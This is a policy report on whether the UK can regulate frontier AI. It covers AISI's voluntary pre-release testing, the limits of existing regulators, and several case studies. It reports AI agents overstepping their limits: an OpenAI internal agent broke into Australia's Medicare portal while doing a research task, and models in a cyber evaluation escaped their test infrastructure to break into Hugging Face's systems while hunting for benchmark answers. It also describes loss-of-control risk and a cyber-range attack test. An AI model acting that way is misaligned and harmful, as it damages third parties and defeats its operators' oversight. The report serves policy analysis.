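# Whether the UK can build frontier AI regulation in time, and what part ARIA plays

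## Frontier AI and UK policy since 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop these models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, tests them by agreement with the developers. No Act of Parliament requires a company to hand over a model, and no UK regulator has the specific job of overseeing frontier models. Ministers have said since early 2024 that binding rules would probably be needed. As of early December 2026, no government had introduced a bill to create them, though AI clauses had recently appeared in a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that covers essential services.

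### Why general-purpose models fit no regulator

The UK government gave its official definitions of foundation models and frontier AI in February 2024, in its response to the consultation on its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A foundation model is trained on a vast quantity of data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the standard rises as the technology improves. A model that met it in 2023 falls far short of it now, and a law with a fixed description of its target would go out of date just as fast.

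Most UK regulators oversee a sector or a kind of activity. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, for example, and Ofcom covers broadcasting, telecoms and online safety. This works fairly well for an AI tool with one use, because a regulator for that use usually exists already. But a general-purpose model is used in many sectors at once. The government gave the example of a biased model underlying both healthcare and recruitment software. The same flaw then causes harm in two sectors under two sets of rules, neither of which easily applies to the company that trained the model.

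Ministers also used a hypothetical case to illustrate liability. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The model was trained on biased hiring records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith. If she brings a discrimination claim, the accountancy firm will commonly be held legally responsible, as will the supplier in limited circumstances. The model's developer is harder to hold responsible, though it may have had the best chance of fixing the problem. The government conceded that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems have the least clear legal responsibilities, even though their systems present some of the greatest potential risk.

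Bias is a familiar harm covered by familiar laws, but the harder cases may not fall within any one sector. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human supervision, can act beyond their instructions. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which a system's operators can no longer adequately monitor, direct or stop it. In 2024 ministers treated this as a debated future risk. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the risk of serious incidents with agents was growing and that government could not rely solely on the companies to manage it.

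### Testing, funding, advising and regulating

AISI tests frontier models, where possible before the public can use them, to find out what they can do and whether their safeguards hold. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) compares this work to crash-testing a car or trialling a new drug. The methods are similar, but the legal position is different. A manufacturer needs official approval before it can sell a new type of car or a new medicine, whereas an AI developer can release a model that AISI has never seen, or one that worried its testers. Ministers said in 2024 that the institute "is not a regulator" and that it would not declare any system "safe", since it was unclear that available techniques could justify such a verdict. When AISI staff find a dangerous capability, they raise it with the developer and with the rest of government.

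The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body set up by statute, funds high-risk, high-reward research, including some on AI safety, but has no power over AI developers. Cavanaugh and Singer describe it as a billion-pound "moonshot" agency.

An adviser, such as the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, gives opinions that a decision-maker may ignore. A regulator has legal power to impose or enforce duties on others, with penalties for breach. Ofcom, for example, enforces the Online Safety Act against companies.

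In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan argued that laws need institutions with the expertise to act on them. Narayan's example was the laws Parliament passed to protect children in mills and factories, which achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833, at first with four people for thousands of mills. Britain's position on frontier AI is nearly the reverse, because AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but there is no frontier AI law to enforce.

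Such a law could take two forms, which differ in how quickly they can be made. An Act of Parliament, or primary legislation, starts as a bill that both Houses debate and may amend. Ministers make regulations, or secondary legislation, and can do so only under powers that an Act has already given them. Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations without amending them, and under the affirmative procedure they take effect only if both Houses approve. An Act might therefore set out who owes a duty and what the penalty is, and leave regulations to cover the parts that date quickly, such as how capable a model must be before the duty applies.

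### The white paper and the new institute

The white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* came out on 29 March 2023 under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields: AI should be safe, secure and robust; it should be fair; it should be suitably transparent and explainable; someone should be accountable for it; and the people it affects should be able to contest what it does and seek redress.

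The principles were non-statutory, so no company could break the law merely by ignoring one. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, argued in the foreword that legislating too early would risk undue burdens on business. The government expected to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to give regulators a duty to have due regard to the principles, but it could drop the idea if monitoring showed no need for it. The duty would not have applied to developers. Ministers also said their plan would not create a new AI regulator.

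The government reasoned that risk depends on how AI is used. A chatbot that summarises a long article poses very different risks from the same technology giving medical advice, so regulators should concentrate on the medical advice. The government repeated this reasoning in 2024, and it still seems right for most AI. It is a weaker guide to a model that is dangerous because of what it could do for anyone who obtains it.

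The government set up a separate £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce to deal with the largest models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) listed the taskforce and a planned AI Safety Summit among the developments likely to significantly affect how the UK governed AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute before the end of 2023. Before the summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, the technology secretary wrote to seven frontier companies asking them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. Leading developers also pledged to give the institute priority access to their systems. Sunak said he would not "rush to regulate", and at that point voluntary commitments were producing results that a bill could hardly have matched in the same time.

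In its February 2024 response, the government kept to that route but no longer expected it to last. It anticipated that all countries would "in time" want mandatory rules on the design, development and deployment of the most capable general-purpose systems. Companies were competing hard to release stronger models, their commercial incentives might not match the public good, and voluntary arrangements would get much harder to run if more firms reached the frontier. The government's rough idea was to apply such rules to a small number of developers, identified by the computing power they used in training and by tests of what their models could do. Its press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, included the case for "targeted, binding requirements" among the headline points but did not promise a bill.

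### A promised bill, and its delays

Before Labour came to power in July 2024, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said the party would put the voluntary codes for frontier AI "on a statutory footing" and require the labs to release their safety data, as PoliticsHome recalled in *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*.

The new government's first chance to act on this was the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the opening of a session of Parliament to set out the laws they plan to pass. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), delivered on 17 July, Keir Starmer's government promised to seek suitable legislation to impose requirements on the developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The published text names a bill in square brackets beside most of its legislative promises, but not beside this one. Reuters reported in *Britain's new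 government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) that the government had stopped short of proposing specific AI laws in a programme of more than 35 bills.

TheFly's *U.K. delays proposals to regulate AI, Guardian reports*, a digest of a June 2025 article by Eleni Courea and Kiran Stacey, describes a short, narrow bill that Labour had planned to introduce within months of taking office. It would have required companies to hand over large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for the institute to test. By June 2025 the government had put this off until 2026 and planned a bill that would cover copyright as well as safety. Including copyright slows the bill, because it sets the whole AI industry against publishers, musicians and film-makers, whereas a rule about testing concerns only a few developers.

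The AI Safety Institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in 2025 but gained no regulatory powers. That December, Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), which cites Politico's Tom Bristow. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the last under Starmer, contained no AI bill, but it included a Regulating for Growth Bill intended to reduce "unnecessary regulation".

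On 18 September 2026, after Starmer had left office, the Guardian reported that his ministers had worked on a law to require testing before a model's launch, and that the plan had lapsed. This is consistent with the short bill the newspaper described in 2025, but two stories from one newspaper are not independent confirmation. Kyle's public pledge was also narrower, since it concerned disclosing safety data rather than handing over a model for inspection. Both accounts nevertheless describe ministers considering whether to turn voluntary access into a legal duty, and no such duty exists.

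### Burnham's break-up of the technology department

Since 2023, all of this work had belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated 22 July, justifies this on the grounds that technology and innovation underpin the whole economy and are not a separate sector. AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, science and innovation to an enlarged business department, and most digital matters to the culture department.

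| Department | Ministers | What it now holds |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office, with the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Louise Haigh, First Secretary of State; Kanishka Narayan | AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, AISI, AI adoption in the public sector |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) | Jonathan Reynolds; Kanishka Narayan | AI policy, data infrastructure, semiconductors, Sovereign AI, AI adoption across the economy |
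| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | Lisa Nandy | Online safety, telecoms, oversight of Ofcom, the Government Digital Service |

Narayan is the only minister who spans the first two rows. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists the post as a joint one, with "AI policy" on the BIST side and "AI Strategy" on the Cabinet Office side, and it is not obvious which heading a frontier AI bill would come under. Narayan attends Cabinet but is not a full member. Leadership of the AI Taskforce is also shared. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports to the prime minister, while Narayan leads it and the taskforce reports jointly to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives its remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth, a description that does not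 include regulating developers.

Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, called abolishing DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, and said such reorganisations could cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversaw DSIT, warned of "overloading" the departments that inherited its work (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that AI policy looked like the most fragmented area, and one consultant told Ball there was no point expecting to get work done before September or October. But DSIT had its own problems, and Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed low morale, perpetual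 restructuring and slow progress among them.

Much of this criticism concerns digital public services and applies only partly to frontier AI. AISI is now close to the prime minister, which could help when a dispute with a developer needs a quick, high-level decision. But the split probably makes it harder to draft a law, which takes longer and needs a stable team with someone clearly in charge. SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* places cyber security policy in DCMS, a different department from the one that houses the government's AI testers.

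Pressure to legislate grew soon after the move. On 8 September the MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human abilities and escape human control. The government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). At the Labour conference that followed, Narayan said there was no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law stood in the way of training a frontier model.

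Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the copyright claim to lawyers. John Buyers of the firm CMS thought Narayan was overstating the position, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners rather than facing a ban. The argument also doesn't cover most of the problem, since foreign companies can train their models abroad and offer them to British users. When Getty Images sued the image-generator company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim over training after accepting there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

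Narayan's tone had changed by 12 October, when the minister said in the speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The same day, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the cyber bill, then in the House of Lords, against cyber and loss-of-control risks from AI.

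## Finding out which UK body can act when a model causes harm

Narayan also promised that Britain would "use every power at our disposal" against AI risks, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Most existing powers belong to regulators rather than ministers. Parliament created those regulators for other purposes, and each can act only on matters its statute covers, such as personal data, social networks, banks or medical devices. Anyone tracing responsibility for a harm therefore has to establish what happened, find a statute that covers it, and check whether that statute applies to the company that built the model or only to the company that used it.

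### What each body can do

| Body | Legal basis | What it can compel | Maximum penalty | Where its remit stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commission | UK GDPR; Data Protection Act 2018 | Documents, inspections, technical reports, interviews, changes to how a firm handles data | £17.5m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Harm that involves no personal data |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Information, changes to a service | £18m or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Services outside the Act, including some chatbots |
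| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition Act 1998; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Information, changes to business practices, tests by designated digital firms | 10% of worldwide turnover | Dangers unrelated to competition or the treatment of consumers |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Information, expert reports, limits on a firm's business | Fines with no upper limit | Most companies that do no regulated financial business |
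| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medical Devices Regulations 2002; Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 | Information, withdrawal or recall of a device | Unlimited fine or prison for defying a notice | Software with no intended medical purpose |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Nothing | None | Any enforcement |

The Information Commission is probably the UK body best placed to act against AI developers, because nearly all of them train on personal data. It took over from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September 2026 with the same powers (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). A 2025 Act had already strengthened those powers, so the regulator can now make a company commission and pay for a technical report on its systems, written to the regulator's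 specification, and can make a person attend an interview. Refusing to answer may lead to a higher fine, and knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer is a crime (UK government, *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet*, 2025). A commissioned report on a frontier model could come quite close to a safety evaluation, but it would have to be about the handling of personal data.

The ICO has already got results from foreign developers. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) describes a supervision programme covering 11 companies, which the ICO chose for their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek, made or promised changes such as clearer information for the public and tougher checks on their safeguards. The ICO thinks that current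 training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, and has raised this with ministers. It has also fined Reddit, an American company, £14.47 million for failing to protect children's personal data. Reddit must pay after withdrawing its appeal, as Wraight (2026) reports in *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*.

Ofcom can fine a company just for failing to answer its questions. In September, it fined a pornography provider £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring a binding information request (Ofcom, 2026). Meta, X and TikTok lost a challenge to Ofcom's demands for content moderation data because they could not show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Fines are harder to collect when a company has no assets in Britain.

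The CMA enforces competition law and, since April 2025, can fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court. It could act against a developer that misled customers about what a model does. TechRound reports that the CMA expects firms to build compliance with consumer law into AI products from the start. The CMA can also require a company to carry out a specified demonstration or test if it has given that company "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital market. No other regulator here comes as close to compulsory model testing, but the power is meant to protect competition and depends on a company's size and market position. The CMA gave Google this status in search in October 2025 but did not include its Gemini assistant.

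The FCA's powers fall mainly on the financial firm that uses a model. If a bank turns down borrowers because of a faulty model, the bank is responsible for the decision, and the FCA can fine it any amount the regulator considers appropriate. The FCA normally cannot act against the model's developer. However, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the financial regulators can then make rules for the services it provides to the industry.

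Whether the MHRA can act depends almost entirely on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. An app sold to diagnose skin cancer is a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't if its developer makes no medical claims for it, even if thousands of people describe their symptoms to it every day. This is the white paper's idea of regulating use rather than technology, and here it lets the developer decide, largely through its marketing, whether the regulator has a role.

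The NCSC has deep technical expertise, gives advice and helps victims of attacks, but it cannot penalise anyone. Under 2018 regulations, operators of essential services such as hospitals and power networks must report serious cyber incidents to their sector regulators, which can fine them up to £17 million. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with its new AI clauses, would amend that system.

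### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Because one model can concern several regulators, the CMA, Ofcom and the ICO set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. The forum is voluntary. Its members share research, publish joint papers and try to keep their guidance consistent. They also ran a pilot service to advise firms whose questions involved more than one regulator. TechRound took one of the joint papers as a sign that the UK and EU were converging on transparency, accountability and risk controls, and advised start-ups to plan for both markets together.

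The forum cannot demand a document, impose a fine or order a member to take up a case. Each regulator keeps its own powers and makes its own decisions. The forum is useful where remits overlap, because two regulators can use it to avoid asking a company the same questions or giving it contradictory advice. But it cannot help with a danger that no member has the power to address. The MHRA and the NCSC are not members, so a medical or cyber case needs separate arrangements.

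### An agent breaks into a health data portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, and then broke into the Medicare portal.

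OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email arrived.

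If the same thing happened to a portal run by an NHS body and the agent obtained personal data, the Information Commission would have grounds to act. Its first and easiest target would be the victim of the break-in, the NHS body, which has a duty to keep personal data secure and must normally report a breach within 72 hours of learning about it. The Commission could demand the body's records, inspect its systems and fine it.

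The Commission could also pursue the developer, since a company whose agent copies personal data has to justify having it. In January 2026 the Commission took the view that agents fall under existing data protection law, according to Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026). Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, later said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". By October the Commission had made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent agent incidents, Stan reports. But the developer could argue that it is outside the Commission's jurisdiction. UK data protection law covers a foreign company when it handles data in connection with a British office, offers goods or services to people in Britain, or monitors their behaviour. An internal research agent running on American servers does not clearly fit any of these.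 If the Commission won the argument, it could fine the developer and order it to stop using the data.

The facts of the Australian breach weaken the position further. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government confirmed some of the files were non-public, but a non-public file need not contain anyone's personal data. If the British breach followed the same pattern, the Commission would probably have no case against the developer.

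The rules on essential services would not help much either. They apply to the operator, which must report incidents that significantly disrupt the service. An incident that left a statistics website running would be unlikely to meet that test.

The remaining option is the police. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, including when someone abroad breaks into a computer in Britain. For the basic offence, a person must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending, so prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in, and they cannot charge the agent.

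To stop the agent, the portal's operator could fix the flaw or block the traffic, with technical help from the NCSC. Unless personal data was involved, no British regulator clearly had the power to order the developer to shut the agent down, preserve its logs or explain what else it had accessed. No rule would clearly have required OpenAI to report sooner, either. In October 2026 the NCSC and AISI were still working out how government should respond to incidents involving agents, according to the Cabinet Office.

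In Australia, political pressure achieved some of what the law did not. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to parliamentarians and described new internal controls. The breach also strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Grok and unlawful images

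British law is strongest on online content, and the Grok case is a fair test of it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available as a separate service and through an account on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, reports spread that people were using the Grok account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, opened a formal investigation a week later, and sent binding information requests the week after that. The investigation had a clear legal basis because X lets users share content with each other, and the Online Safety Act requires such services to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly once aware of it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the possible penalties include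 a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from the platform or internet providers to block it.

Ofcom had less power over the standalone version of Grok. In a February 2026 update, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, an image it creates without searching the internet is generally not, unless the image is pornographic or other users can share it through the service. For pornography the chatbot generates, the main duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service, although it could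 examine xAI's age checks. If the same model produced the same image on X, Ofcom could pursue its spread there.

Criminal law covers part of the gap. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one, was already illegal, and from 6 February it also became illegal to create such an image or ask for one. These offences are aimed at the person who makes the request. The company that built the model faced a greater threat from the data protection regulator, the ICO, because a deepfake of a real person uses that person's data. On 3 February the ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI. It covers how xAI developed Grok and how people used it, including whether there were adequate safeguards against harmful images. The investigation was still open in October, and the ICO had paused its routine supervision of xAI in the meantime.

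Ofcom's investigation had produced no finding by its latest update on 14 October, nine months after it opened. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It set aside the duties to protect children after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography, but it may return to them. That fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. If Ofcom decides there are reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law on illegal content, it must issue a provisional notice and consider X's response before making a final decision.

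Ofcom did achieve something. X said within weeks that it had introduced measures to deal with the images, and it fixed the age-check fault once Ofcom raised it. A company may well change its behaviour before any fine, because an investigation is costly and embarrassing. But after nine months Ofcom had not ruled on whether X had broken the law, even though the harm was well publicised and the Act was written for online content.

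Ofcom thinks its emergency powers are too slow. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can begin the court process only while a service is still in breach, and cannot seek a blocking order just because a company has not paid a fine. Even a temporary order requires about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that the committee consider letting Ofcom order interim action itself in urgent cases.

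Meanwhile, the rules on content were tightening. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* noted in February that the government planned to close the legal loophole for chatbots. In September Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Both changes would make a repeat of the Grok episode easier to deal with. But they concern what a service shows or produces, and a model can be dangerous before it produces anything unlawful.

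### A model with a dangerous biological capability

Imagine an American company releases a model that can guide someone with modest laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. Independent researchers discover this a week later. As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused the model, and the company refuses to withdraw it.

The Information Commission could ask what personal data the model was trained on, but the danger has nothing to do with personal data. Ofcom would have little basis to act, because the Online Safety Act covers content that people encounter, not a model's capabilities. The Act also generally wouldn't cover a private text conversation that involves no web search. If the chatbot did search the web, Ofcom could ask about illegal material in its answers, but accurate laboratory advice to a student is not obviously illegal. The FCA and the MHRA have no role because the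 model is neither a financial service nor a medical device. The NCSC could advise on any cyber risks.

The CMA might have the best case, but only because of the company's advertising. If the company had told consumers that the model was safe, the CMA could demand its evidence and perhaps fine it for a misleading claim. The CMA would have a weaker case against a company that had openly admitted the danger.

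Britain's strict laws on biological weapons were written for physical materials. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans developing or possessing biological agents that have no peaceful justification. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a laboratory must notify the Home Office before it keeps certain dangerous pathogens, but an AI company need not notify anyone before it releases a model that could help someone make one. Terrorism law can punish a person who gives weapons training to someone they know intends to use it, but a developer with millions of anonymous users doesn't know what they intend.

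Ministers might try using emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. A sufficiently alarming model could perhaps qualify, though a court might doubt that a capability nobody had used amounted to an emergency. Any regulations would lapse after 30 days, but the government could make new ones. The regulations would also be hard to enforce against a company with no presence in Britain. If the company had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), other people would already have copies that an order to the company could not recall.

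AISI could confirm the researchers' findings but could not order a withdrawal. Narayan publicly told companies in this position, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The Cabinet Office mentions no power to enforce this.

Most developers would probably withdraw the model or add safeguards if the government called, since none would want to be linked to a biological attack, but this relies on the company's goodwill. In the portal and Grok cases, some regulator or police force had a plausible way to act against somebody, even if it was slow or targeted the wrong party. Here, the people best placed to see the danger can only ask the developer to act. An order would be most useful before anyone had used the model, but existing powers mostly depend on someone having already broken a rule, and no British rule forbids releasing a model because of what it could do.

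### Whether copyright law already bans frontier training

Narayan's claim that Britain has in effect banned superintelligence would matter a great deal here if it were right, because a model that nobody could lawfully train in Britain would at least not come from a British laboratory. The minister stated the copyright part of the argument strongly, telling a Politico event that it was "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" built on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

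Training a model involves copying enormous amounts of text, images and other work. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 generally requires the owner's permission to copy a protected work, and its exception for computer analysis covers only non-commercial research. A company that trained a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed books and articles would therefore be taking a serious legal risk.

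But that is far from a ban, because a developer may lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. Breese reports that John Buyers, the CMS lawyer, took Narayan to mean that rights over very large datasets are difficult and expensive to obtain. Even unlicensed copying is unlikely to be a crime, though it could lead to a civil claim.

A civil claim can still seriously harm a developer, because a court can award compensation and grant an injunction that might stop a training run. But the copyright owner decides whether to sue, and a minister worried about biological weapons has no role in the claim. An owner who wants payment may settle for a licence fee and let the training continue.

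British copyright law largely doesn't cover training abroad, as Getty's abandoned training claim against Stability AI showed. But Getty also argued that the finished model was an unlawful copy of its photographs when it came into Britain. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model did not store or reproduce the images. Getty then took its case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins there, copyright owners could have a claim over some models trained overseas and supplied in Britain.

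Even that would not make copyright a safety law, because courts would consider whether the developer copied protected work, not what the model can do. A company that had paid for all its training data would have a complete defence, even if its model could explain how to make the virus.

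## Getting access to models before release

The government has no power to stop a dangerous release, so it has to find the danger early and persuade the developer to act. AISI gets access to many of the leading models before release, but only because their developers agree to it.

### How AISI obtains and tests a model

Developers decide whether to give AISI access to a model before release, which version to provide and for how long. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, Narayan said AISI already received recent core frontier models before deployment from developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Narayan also said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach.

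By October the government was working to keep that access. Narayan told Parliament that it had spent several weeks in talks to "retain access" for AISI before release, meeting the labs and the US government at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The US government's involvement suggests that a company's consent may no longer be enough. AISI announced in April 2024 that it and its American counterpart had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, but the agreement cannot oblige companies to provide that access.

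How much testers can learn depends on which version of a model they get. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s first published exercise, in April 2024, used models that were already public. According to its *Fourth progress report*, the exercise covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and how well models could act on their own. Anyone can run tests like these through a public interface, but a public model often refuses dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

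Testing a version with its safeguards switched off gives a better idea of what a criminal could do with a stolen copy, or after finding a way round the refusals. Testers who have internal information about how a developer's filters work can also go straight to the likely weak points. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI non-public details of its safeguards as well as models without them, and that AISI had sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The developer still chooses what to share, so AISI may not know what has been withheld.

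AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical specialists. Narayan's October statement does not give its budget. The £100 million that ministers announced for its predecessor in 2023 was start-up money, so it is a poor guide to AISI's annual spending.

Developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Others in government also learn of models' dangerous abilities, and the public sees what AISI chooses to publish. The arrangement works best when AISI and the developer want the same thing, as they usually do when the developer can fix a flaw before launch.

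If a company refuses access, AISI can wait and test the public version, as it did in 2024. A company that grants access can still dispute the findings and release the model. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and government testers disagree about safety. AISI could publish its objections, but a company that felt ambushed might not share its next model.

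Even testing before release can come too late. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. eWeek reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in the test infrastructure to reach the internet, and were looking for solutions to the benchmark they were being tested on. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was also running inside OpenAI. Neither case involved a member of the public using a product, so a check timed to a product launch could easily have missed both.

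### The Zero Energy test

AISI's test of three OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, shows what voluntary access can produce. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a series of harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy.

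The Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately weak path for models to find, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. A model therefore had to discover a route that the designers had not planned.

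| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the "five hours" reported in headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

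The conditions favoured the models. They ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how they perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Real defenders might well notice an intruder that needs 15 hours. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the absolute result, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range.

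AISI could not have obtained this result through the public interface, because the safeguards would have interfered with the test. It needed a model without them, which OpenAI supplied before launch. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the top level of the company's risk scale. A voluntary system works more easily when the company and the government agree about the danger, as they did here.

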